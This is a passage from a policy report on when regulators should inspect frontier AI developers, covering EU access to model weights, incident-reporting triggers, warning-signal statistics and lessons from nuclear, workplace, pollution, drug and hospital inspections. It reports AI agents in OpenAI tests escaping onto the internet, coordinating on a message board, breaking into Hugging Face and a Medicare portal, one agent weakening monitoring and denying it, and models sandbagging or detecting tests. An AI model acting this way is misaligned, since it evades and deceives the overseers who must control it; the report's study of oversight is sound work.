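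Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, emphasize resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would prepare society to withstand harm from AI instead of trying to control who has powerful models. If Services Australia had found the weakness in its Medicare portal earlier, it could have kept out both OpenAI's agent and human hackers. Resilience also protects against models from countries that friendly inspectors can't enter. But better defences for public systems don't explain why an agent attacked them, and a government can pay for those defences and also inspect developers.

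### Secrets and model weights

Trade associations objected to compulsory access in April 2026, when the European Commission was consulting on its rules for evaluating models. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that it was contradictory for regulators to expect developers to guard their model weights closely while the Commission demanded access to them. BSA warned that the weights are a target for foreign states and organised crime. It also feared that governments with "weaker security, rule-of-law, or adversarial interests" would follow the EU's example and demand the same access.

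CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the access "clearly disproportionate". The association wanted it to be a last resort and preferred tests through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. It also worried that an expert who evaluated several competing companies might leak one company's secrets to another.

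In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) defended the Commission on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Tests through an API can miss some of the most serious risks. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that it could not reliably tell whether the model was deliberately underperforming. An evaluator who can examine a model's internals has a better chance of finding out.

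The two sides are closer than they first appear. BSA would accept tests in a secure environment where the developer keeps custody of the weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors work in secure rooms or on monitored devices, and they note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Most of the danger comes from a copy of the weights leaving the company. An inspector who works on the company's own machines doesn't need a copy, so a visit can be safer than a demand for files. A visit would also set a better precedent, because a developer could tell a hostile government that even the EU doesn't take the weights.

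The associations also objected to the Commission's power to make a company switch off its logging during an evaluation. BSA argued that the company then couldn't check whether officials had used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe said the power conflicts with the AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. Uuk welcomed the power as a way to stop companies from watching the tests.

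BSA had the better solution here, a logging procedure that both sides agree on. The log could record everything the officials did, and a third party could keep it from the company until the evaluation was over. The final regulation does not prevent the Commission from agreeing to such a log.

### Delay, cost and smaller companies

The fee for an audit is small for a leading developer. At $5 million a year, one of the deepest audits would cost 0.15% of the spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER bill's top group. Delay could cost much more. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in a June essay that developers recover a model's training cost in the first few months of its broad release. SmarterX's account of the essay adds that every week of delay therefore threatens their business.

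This is a strong argument against making every model wait for official approval. It is weaker against a triggered inspection, which may concern a test that finished months ago. Reading old logs takes up engineers' time but doesn't have to hold up a release.

CCIA Europe also objected to the power to suspend a model during an investigation, because a suspension would affect the businesses that had built products on the model as well as its developer. Uuk argues that the Commission must be able to act fast because of this same dependence, since a fault in a widely used model can quickly spread to all those businesses.

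CCIA Europe also asked for at least four weeks to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, instead of the draft's minimum of 14 days. That seems reasonable, because officials would already have their evidence by then and could still use interim measures in an emergency.

The fixed cost of an audit takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue, and large companies might welcome rules that keep out competitors. Lawmakers have responded by exempting smaller developers. For a company just above the Illinois threshold, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. But a revenue threshold can exempt a dangerous company. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products. A company with no sales would be exempt from audits both in Illinois and under the FRONTIER bill, however powerful its models were.

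### Political misuse

A government could use inspections to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a rival. Critics point to the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Ball argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory licensing, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new agency wouldn't be safe from political pressure either.

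Ball and Thomas would both limit officials' influence over inspections. Ball wants the government to certify private auditors, much as it licenses accountants, and let them conduct the reviews. Thomas relies on a board whose members the president can't remove. These measures would make selective inspections harder, but they wouldn't have prevented the events of June, because the government used export controls, which required no inspection. A proper inspection might have helped Anthropic by producing findings it could answer. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the government to state its grounds for any emergency order against a model and the conditions for lifting the order.

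Inspections can give officials access to a company's internal messages, a danger that export controls don't create. Limits on what inspectors may look for would help, as would a list of triggers that the law sets in advance.

Companies also want a chance to object. PPC Land (2026) reported a complaint from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that the Commission's draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. BSA asked for oral hearings and an independent official to oversee the procedure, as in EU competition cases. A hearing after investigators have collected the evidence would do little harm to an investigation. Letting companies contest access beforehand would give a dishonest company time to delete its logs, so for surprise visits it would be better for a judge to review the request without telling the company.

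## Which warning signals should trigger an inspection

If the law fixes the triggers for an inspection in advance, developers know when to expect inspectors, and officials can't make up a reason afterwards. Possible triggers come from the developer itself, its employees, outsiders and measurements of its computers' activity. A good trigger appears often where there is a serious hidden problem, appears rarely where there isn't, and is hard for the developer to suppress, but no candidate does well on all three.

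### What developers must report

The most obvious trigger is a developer's own report of a critical safety incident. A company knows its own systems and has little reason to exaggerate, so such a report is strong evidence that something went wrong. But the company can also easily suppress this signal by making its monitoring less sensitive or classifying an incident as minor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's provides an independent way to verify what developers submit.

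Four sets of rules define what counts as an incident: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the Code's chapter on safety. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise the Californian and European rules, which differ from the bill as follows:

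| | SB 53 | FRONTIER bill | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone steals model weights** | Only if it leads to death or injury | Yes | Yes |
| **The developer loses control of a model** | Only if it leads to death or injury | Yes | Only if it causes a listed harm, such as a serious security breach |
| **A model deceives its developer to get around controls** | Yes, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it causes a listed harm |
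| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act both shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Kodama and Chen describe the RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, except that it sets a 72-hour deadline and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Its list of incidents is therefore probably close to California's.

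California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it has killed or injured somebody. The law was in force in July 2026, but it probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody physically. The FRONTIER bill would have required a report, because it covers a loss of control even when no harm results. If the AI Act covers internal tests, the break-in looks like a serious security breach under the EU Code, and OpenAI would have had five days to report it.

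Deception is the only case that both American texts cover before any harm occurs, and they exclude tests designed to provoke it. The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied it might qualify, but an agent that did so openly because it misread an instruction probably would not. The second agent's behaviour might still be a loss of control under the FRONTIER bill, but the bill doesn't define that term. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. She adds that the US has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them.

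The reporting deadlines also run from different moments. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered, while the bill's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by prolonging an internal review. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the bill had been law and the break-in had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and someone there would still have had to alert the Australian government.

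A late or missing report is also a warning signal. Officials can't tell that an incident report is missing if they don't know about the incident, but they can tell when a document with a fixed due date hasn't arrived. For example, large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary may be missing only because an employee was away, and a company with something to hide can send an uninformative one on time.

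Late incident reports are harder to spot than they should be. SB 53, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, although the deadline depends on the date of discovery. California could fix this by adding that date to the form.

### Employees who speak up or leave

An employee can report things that outsiders cannot see, such as an alert that a manager ignored. A tip that names a system and a date is easy to check, so a false one wastes little of an inspector's time. But an employee may see only part of the company, or may be making the report out of anger about something else. The company can also reduce the number of tips by limiting who knows about a problem or by making employees afraid of losing their jobs.

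SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, which would include a developer's breach of its own safety framework. Kwon and Casper find no protection for whistleblowers in the RAISE Act. In the EU, people whose contracts fall under EU law have been protected against retaliation since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

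These protections suit someone who already knows that something is seriously wrong. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents on an improvised message board in late May might not have been able to point to a violation or a catastrophic danger. Protecting anyone who reports a failed safeguard in good faith would be more useful to a regulator that wants early warnings.

Resignations are a vaguer signal. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

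Robinson's departure is probably the more useful of the two to an inspector, because the person in charge of a company's safety reports should know how accurate they are. A general warning about extinction may be correct without pointing to any particular fault at the company. Either resignation would justify an interview, but not a search of the company's files. An interview takes little effort and might produce the specific evidence that a search requires.

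People also leave for more money, or because they are exhausted. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged safety-minded staff to quit the frontier companies, so a resignation after that date may be weaker evidence of conditions at a particular employer. Several departures from one team within a few weeks would still be notable. A company can't hide a departure for long, but it can pay someone to keep quiet about the reasons. Each departure also leaves one fewer person inside who might report the next problem.

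### Victims, evaluators and customers

A victim's report is among the best signals, because the developer can't suppress it and a break-in leaves evidence on somebody else's computers. But it comes after the harm, and it depends on the victim noticing the break-in, which the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not. A victim may also be unable to tell whose agent it was. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill both let the public report incidents, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A regulator that wants to hear from victims should at least commit to reading their reports.

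Another kind of warning signal is an outside evaluation that contradicts a company's claims. Suppose a company states that its model can't plan a cyberattack and an evaluator finds that it can. The company may have tested badly or hidden the result. But the evaluator may have given the model better tools or more time, or the model may have behaved differently in one of the tests because it detected that it was being tested. A regulator can often find out which explanation is right by asking both sides for their logs before it sends inspectors.

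A company can easily silence an evaluator who works by invitation by ending the arrangement. The FRONTIER bill would require licensed verifiers to describe any serious limits on their access in their reports to the government, so shutting a verifier out of a test programme would itself create a warning signal.

Alerts from the EU's scientific panel should rarely be false alarms, because independent experts have already considered the evidence. Developers can't block these alerts. But the panel has no inspectors and has to work largely from what others have found or what the Commission obtains for it, so its alerts will often arrive late and repeat signals officials have already seen.

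Firms that build products on a model use it all day and may be the first to notice that an update has made it less safe. The AI Act gives them a right to complain to the AI Office, and signatories of the Code of Practice have to tell them how to report incidents. Some complaints will really be about prices or outages, and some firms will stay silent because they depend on the developer for their main product.

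All these outsiders see little or nothing of a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circle in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." The most worrying models may therefore produce the fewest signals, so an agency shouldn't treat a lack of signals as reassuring.

### Signals from measurement

Unexplained computing use is a warning signal that doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. If a developer's chips are doing far more work than its declared projects can explain, it may be training a model in secret, or an agent may be running jobs that nobody ordered. Usually the explanation will be more ordinary, such as a surge in customers. A developer that rents chips can't hide its total use from the cloud company, though it can spread the work among several suppliers. A developer that owns its data centres also controls the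 measurements of their use. Total use also reveals only large projects. The agents that reached Hugging Face were taking part in a test that OpenAI had ordered, so their computing use probably looked normal.

Stolen weights are easy to recognize once a copy appears online. The theft shows that the company's security failed, and fixing the security will not get the weights back. A false alarm is possible if somebody trains an imitation on the model's answers and passes it off as the original. The greater danger is that a spy copies the weights secretly. The company may never find out, and if it does, it may be the only one to know. The public then depends on a rule requiring the company to report the theft. California's rule would require a report only after the theft had led to death or injury.

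When monitoring software stops working, it sends no alerts, so a lack of alerts is no longer evidence that nothing is wrong. Most such failures are ordinary software faults. A large company will have many of them and can easily hide them.

A regulator could ask developers to have their monitoring systems send a regular "heartbeat" message, so that a missing message raises the alarm. Engineers often use such messages to confirm that a machine is working. A dishonest company could fake them, but the known cases of 2026 were accidents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that intermittent oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to supervise agents, which supports a continuous signal.

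### How much a signal is worth

The value of a warning signal depends on how often it appears at developers with no serious hidden problem. Suppose that 5% of developers have such a problem, and that a signal appears at 60% of those and at 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 developers, 50 have the problem, and 30 of them show the signal. Of the other 950, 95 also show it. A developer that shows the signal therefore has a 30 in 125, or 24%, chance of having the problem.

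Because the problem is rare, even a fairly good signal is a false alarm about three times out of four. The absence of a signal is only mildly reassuring, since 20 of the 875 developers without one (2.3%) have the problem.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. With the same rates, 18 of the 30 guilty companies would also produce the second signal, but on average only 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones would. The chance that a company with both signals is guilty would then be 18/27.5, or 65%. A third independent signal with the same rates would raise that chance to 92%.

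Two signals are independent here if, among companies with the problem, those that show the first signal are no more likely than the others to show the second, and the same is true among companies without the problem. Real signals rarely meet this condition. For example, if a newspaper prints an employee's story, a customer reads it and complains, and the scientific panel then issues an alert, the regulator has received three signals that all come from one employee.

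Suppose that, once the first signal is public, a complaint follows at 80% of the companies with a problem and at 50% of those without one. The complaint raises the chance that a company has a problem only from 24% to 34%. Officials should therefore ask each source where their information came from. A tip from an engineer and an unusual reading from a data centre together are stronger evidence than many complaints from people who read the same article.

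A signal is also weaker evidence when companies can suppress it. If half of the guilty companies that would have shown the first signal hide it, the chance that a company showing it has a problem falls from 24% to 14%.

The next step is to decide what to do at each level of suspicion. Suppose that finding a serious problem early prevents $50 million of harm, and that an agency has three possible responses:

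| Response | Cost to both sides | Share of serious problems it finds | Best choice when the chance of a problem exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written questions** | $50,000 | 10% | 1% |
| **Short visit** | $2 million | 40% | 13% |
| **Full investigation** | $10 million | 80% | 40% |

Each threshold is the extra cost of a response divided by the extra harm it would prevent if there were a serious problem. A full investigation costs $8 million more than a short visit and finds another 40% of serious problems, which prevents $20 million of harm on average when there is a problem. The full investigation is therefore worth the extra cost when the chance of a serious problem is above 8/20, or 40%.

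On these invented figures, the agency would send questions to every developer, including those with no warning signals. It would make a short visit after one signal and start a full investigation after two independent ones. Two signals with a common origin, at 34%, would still justify only a visit.

The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If an early discovery prevented $5 billion of damage, the threshold for a full investigation would fall to 0.4%, and the agency would want to investigate every developer all the time. It wouldn't have the staff, so it would use the signals mainly to decide where to go first. Frontier AI is probably closer to this case, so a weak signal of a catastrophic fault can warrant a visit before a strong signal of a minor one.

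Nobody knows the true rates for AI developers, and an agency would need at least some random inspections to estimate them.

### How the nuclear regulator grades its response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already matches its inspections to the seriousness of an event. In Management Directive 8.3, NRC (2023) describes three kinds of "reactive" inspection, its term for triggered ones:

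| Response | Team | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Special inspection** | One or more experts from the regional office, with outside help if needed | The head of the region |
| **Augmented inspection team** | Regional experts, with staff from headquarters or other regions, or contractors, as needed | The head of the region, after consulting headquarters |
| **Incident investigation team** | Experts with as little past involvement in the plant as possible, under a senior manager | The agency's executive director |

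The directive sets no fixed team sizes. A special inspection can involve just two people, as in NS Energy's *NRC starts special inspection at Farley nuclear power plant*. For the highest level, the NRC matches the team size to the event.

The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023, with a newer edition issued in May 2025) explains how officials choose between the levels. They start with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether a safety function failed, whether systems interacted in an unexpected way, whether equipment has failed repeatedly, and whether other plants could have the same fault.

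If any answer is yes, analysts estimate the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong and which equipment was out of service.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally adds no inspection if it estimates the chance of core damage from an event at below one in a million. From one in 100,000, the regional office has to involve headquarters, because the event may call for an augmented inspection team. The highest band begins at one in 1,000. A second scale, for the chance of a large, early release of radiation, has thresholds ten times lower. The ranges for different responses deliberately overlap so that officials can send a stronger team when they don't trust the estimate. Officials generally have to file a written decision within seven days.

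The NRC uses plain descriptions for events that don't fit a probability model. If an intruder gets into a plant's protected area, officials must consider the highest level of response. Confirmed tampering with important safety equipment calls for considering an augmented team, and a substantial failure of the intruder detection system calls for considering a special inspection. An unusually complex or poorly understood event can also justify the highest level of response.

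Each inspection has a charter that sets its scope. The highest-level team has 45 days to report on what happened and why. It must consider whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own earlier work was adequate, but it may not assess whether the plant broke the rules. Other staff do that separately, which may make people at the plant more willing to talk.

Most events that the NRC evaluates don't lead to an inspection. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) counted 112 evaluations between January 2018 and July 2022, which led to ten special inspections. It also found 28 evaluations that staff had filed incorrectly, which led to three more. That is about one inspection for every eleven evaluations, and all 13 inspections were at the lowest level.

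This could mean that the screening works well, or that officials are reluctant to send inspectors. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the NRC had made only one of the 140 forms public. The auditors also found that in 55 of the first 112 forms, staff had not properly justified their "no" answers. The NRC has since set up a review of the system every five years, starting in January 2025. It still uses the system. In March 2026, it announced a special inspection of the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey, which had lost its outside power supply during a winter storm (NRC, 2026).

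### What an AI regulator would lack

The biggest gap is in estimating the probability that an incident would have led to catastrophe. Engineers have recorded failures of reactor pumps, valves and generators for decades, so analysts can work out how close a given event came to disaster. Nobody has a comparable model for an AI agent that gets onto the internet. If an official claimed that the Hugging Face break-in had a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the number would be a guess, and a company's lawyers would challenge it on those grounds.

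The NRC also has better information than an AI regulator would. Kwon and Casper point out that NRC inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. The inspectors can supply facts for an evaluation within hours. An AI regulator would have to start with the developer's own account of the accident.

Nuclear plants need a licence to operate, while AI developers do not. After a serious event at a plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can get the operator to commit in writing to preserve data, leave failed equipment alone and stay shut down until the agency agrees to a restart. The EU's power to order a company to preserve data covers AI systems but not models. The NRC also keeps a list of people with formal training in incident investigation, which an AI regulator would have to build from a very small pool.

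The yes-or-no questions are much easier to copy. "Did an agent reach a network that the test should have kept it off?" can be answered without estimating a probability or agreeing on a definition of loss of control. An AI regulator could write a dozen such questions in a week and improve them as it learned. It would also need a list of trivial events to ignore, as the NRC has for simple reactor shutdowns, or companies would send it more reports than it could handle.

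### The Hugging Face break-in under a graded system

Suppose OpenAI had been required to report every such "yes" within 72 hours. In late May, an internal team saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. Alone, this might have been a weak signal, since many harmless tests probably go wrong in similar ways. An agency would have sent written questions in early June and asked OpenAI to keep the logs.

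The alert of 27 June, which staff traced to the agents' message board, would have turned this into a repeated failure and justified a short visit. The outage on 4 July would have been a third signal. All three concerned the behaviour of agents in OpenAI's tests, so they were not independent and the agency couldn't simply multiply the odds. But it would have had all three in one file. An inspector who had read the file could have told the staff handling the outage about the message board, about a week before the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

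Inspectors might have needed the whole week just to get their passes. The company might also have answered "no" to the question in May, if the team that saw the agents hadn't told whoever filled in the form. Still, the agency would have had some chance of preventing the break-in, whereas a regulator that waited for the public announcement on 21 July would have had none.

By then the case would have called for an independent team, the highest level of response, because an agent had entered another organisation's systems and nobody yet fully understood how. The NRC also asks whether other plants could have the same fault. If an agency overseeing AI developers had asked the equivalent question and the answer was yes, it would have sent letters to every developer that ran similar hacking tests, including Anthropic. Anthropic started checking its own records within two days without a letter, but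 an agency can't count on every developer to do that.

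## Evidence from other industries on targeting and surprise

Nobody has run an experiment on inspections of AI developers, so the evidence has to come from regulators of workplaces, factories, hospitals and drugs. Researchers in those fields have studied both which company to inspect and whether to tell it beforehand.

### Random visits to Californian workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. After the inspections, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the others. The plausible ranges for these reductions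 are wide, from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs.

Levine told a congressional subcommittee in June 2012 that the drop in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The inspections didn't noticeably hurt the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others. By a rough estimate that relies on many assumptions, each inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost work over five years.

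The study falls a little short of the clinical trial Levine compared it to. The researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had picked. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review rated the causal evidence as "moderate", though it accepted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

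The team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of from the logs that employers must keep by law. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, federal OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by counting incident reports could be misled in the same way, because a developer that improved its monitoring after a visit would discover more incidents.

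The study covers only random visits, although about half of all state and federal safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident. Levine explained to Congress why the effect of those triggered inspections is hard to measure. Suppose a warehouse has four injuries in an average year but, through bad luck, eight this year, and that high count triggers an inspection. Next year the warehouse will probably be back to about four, whether or not the inspectors did anything useful. In a before-and-after comparison, the inspection would appear to have halved the injuries.

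The same problem would arise after an AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began stopping the tests behind their break-ins before any official is known to have asked them to. If inspectors had arrived that week, they could easily have taken credit for the improvement. Good evidence on triggered inspections is therefore scarce. The closest substitute is research on targeting in general, where officials use what they know about risk to choose whom to visit.

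### More visits in Gujarat

The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules require, so officials choose which ones to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with the board, that tested what extra visits would achieve if officials didn't choose the factories.

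The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments, a lottery assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and left 479 as they were. Each plant in the first group was certain to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, which adds up to about three visits a year.

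In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the first group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the limits. But the board was no more likely to catch plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. The first group complied only slightly more often, and its average emissions didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

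This is partly because the board saved its costly penalties for extreme polluters. A plant somewhat over the limit had little to fear from one inspection or from three. Likewise, if a law sends inspectors to AI developers but serious penalties almost never follow, doubling the number of visits may change very little.

When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected of polluting. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the officials' choices and used the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In their simulations, the inspections that officials targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

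The threefold figure comes from the model, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it holds only if the model is roughly right. It is still striking because Duflo and colleagues also found that the board had poor information about pollution. Officials with only a rough idea of which plants were dirty did much better than a lottery would have, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

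### How many more injuries OSHA could have prevented

A study of federal workplace inspections in the United States by Johnson and colleagues avoids some of the weaknesses of the Californian one, because the researchers had the lists OSHA used. According to an appendix to the paper, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries each year. It put about 3,500 with the highest rates of serious injury on a primary list and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary list. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary list reported an average of 12.8 injuries a year that were bad enough to keep someone from their normal job. The average for all private employers was 2.3.

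Every workplace on a local office's list had already given a warning signal, a high injury rate. If the office couldn't visit them all, software chose the targets at random. Inspectors then arrived unannounced and explained that they had come because of the injury rate.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied 16,141 workplace listings from 2001 to 2010 and found that each randomly assigned OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

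Predicting where an inspection will help most is difficult because it requires data on the effects of thousands of earlier inspections. But OSHA could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were predicted, and injuries are much easier to predict. The gains were similar when the models used only data that OSHA would have had at the time. A later essay, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), urged the agency to adopt this approach.

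OSHA's targeting relied on injury figures that employers reported themselves, so the agency took two precautions against cheating. It checked a random sample of survey answers against the employers' own logs, with large fines for inaccurate answers. Each year it also put some workplaces on the inspection list because they hadn't answered or had reported suspiciously few injuries. An AI regulator could copy both precautions. A developer that runs thousands of agents and reports no incidents may be very careful or may not be looking for them, and an inspection is one way to find out which.

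### Why random visits can work and targeted ones work better

Random visits reduced injuries in the United States but did little in Gujarat, where the visits officials chose themselves did well. These results need not conflict, because a random visit can do some good even if the same inspector could have done more elsewhere.

Suppose 90 workplaces have five serious injuries a year each and another ten have 20 each, and a visit prevents 10% of the injuries at the place visited. An agency can afford ten visits:

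| How the agency chooses its ten targets | Injuries prevented in a year |
|---|---|
| By lottery | 6.5 on average |
| It finds all ten dangerous workplaces | 20 |
| It finds five of them, and the other five visits go to safer ones | 12.5 |
| It finds none of them | 5 |

The lottery works, but perfect targeting works about three times as well, and even an agency that is wrong half the time does nearly twice as well as the lottery. The last row is the worrying one for AI, because if the most dangerous companies are also the best at suppressing warnings, an agency that trusts the warnings will do worse than the lottery.

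The example doesn't explain why random visits achieved more in the United States than in Gujarat. Penalties are one likely reason, because OSHA typically fined employers for the violations its inspectors found. Another may be that employers save money by preventing injuries, and an inspector may point out a danger they had missed. A factory that cleans its smoke pays for something that mostly benefits its neighbours. Similarly, an AI developer has its own reasons to prevent a break-in that would embarrass it, but less reason to spend heavily on a remote danger to everyone else.

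### For-cause inspections of drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes for-cause, or triggered, inspections after complaints from consumers, reports of defective products or warnings from manufacturers. In March 2020, during the pandemic, the FDA stopped most routine visits and kept only the most urgent inspections, which gives a rough indication of what happens when an agency relies more heavily on triggered inspections.

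GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Drug Safety* (2024) that 13% of the FDA's drug inspections in fiscal year 2019 led to the agency's most serious finding, that the faults called for official action. The share was 30% in 2021, when for-cause inspections outnumbered routine ones. FDA officials told GAO that for-cause inspections are more likely to turn up faults, which may explain the increase.

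The FDA made 1,671 inspections in 2019 and only 365 in 2021. The percentages imply that it found about 220 seriously deficient plants in the first year and about 110 in the second, even though each visit in 2021 was more likely to find one. An analysis led by the economist Emily Cuddy suggested that the pause in onsite inspections may have harmed drug quality (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*).

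The comparison is imperfect because the mix of plants also changed. In 2021, 84% of the inspections were in the United States, up from 42% in 2019. Still, the figures are a reason not to judge triggered inspections by how often they find problems.

For its routine visits, the FDA combines risk scores with a time limit. When it planned for fiscal year 2020, it had enough staff to visit 1,500 of about 4,200 plants, according to an earlier GAO report. It reserved 450 visits for plants that had never had a routine inspection or had gone five years without one, whatever their risk score. The other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest scores, which reflect a plant's products, its record and the time since its last visit. Officials give priority to plants that have gone uninspected because they don't know how risky those plants are. That reasoning would apply to an AI developer that no inspector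 had ever visited, though five years would be far too long to wait.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

The best experiment on surprise inspections comes from Danish hospitals, and it found no benefit from surprise. For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals and assigned 12 by lottery to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. In each survey, a doctor and a nurse visit the hospital to check whether wards follow national standards.

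The researchers gave every hospital the date of a meeting with management and let it assume that the surveyors would come in the two days before. The surveyors did so at hospitals in the announced group but arrived about three months early at the others. They checked 113 items in each department they visited, which produced 16,202 usable ratings.

Hospitals in the unannounced group fell short on 4.0% of the ratings, compared with 3.5% in the announced group. After adjustment, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The groups also did not differ significantly on six standards critical to patient safety.

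The trial rules out a large benefit from surprise in these hospitals, but not a moderate one. Within the margin of error, surprise visits could increase the rate of faults found by up to 2.5 percentage points, from 3.5% to about 6%. Ratings from the same hospital also resembled each other much more than the researchers had expected, so the trial contained far less information than 16,202 independent ratings would. For the same reason, a study of a million agent runs at four AI companies would contain far less information than a million independent runs.

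A more important limit is that the results had no official consequences for the hospitals. The researchers had agreed not to publish results for individual hospitals or let them affect accreditation, the official recognition that a hospital meets the standards. Danish doctors were also already complaining about survey paperwork. Managers who knew the date therefore had little reason to spend weeks preparing, so the two groups may have behaved alike. Hospitals in the surprise group were also expecting a visit three months later, so some may have begun to prepare.

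Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three earlier articles on the subject. They had inspectors visit Dutch nursing homes unannounced and return later with notice. The surprise visits gave a better picture of the care residents received, but didn't reveal more risks or different ones. Announced visits were better for judging how the home was organised. The order of the visits makes the comparison uncertain, because a home could fix problems between visits and the inspectors might already know where to look when they returned.

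That split makes sense for AI too. To understand how a developer decides whether to release a model, inspectors need access to managers and documents, which is easier to arrange with notice. To see whether staff respond to alerts at night, they would do better to arrive unannounced at night.

Klerks and colleagues also found that surprise visits burdened the homes less, presumably because staff spent less time preparing. Ehlers and colleagues saw no sign that surprise visits were more inconvenient, and the surveyors had no trouble finding the people or data they needed. An AI developer's secrecy rules would make a surprise visit harder to accommodate than a hospital's secrecy rules do.

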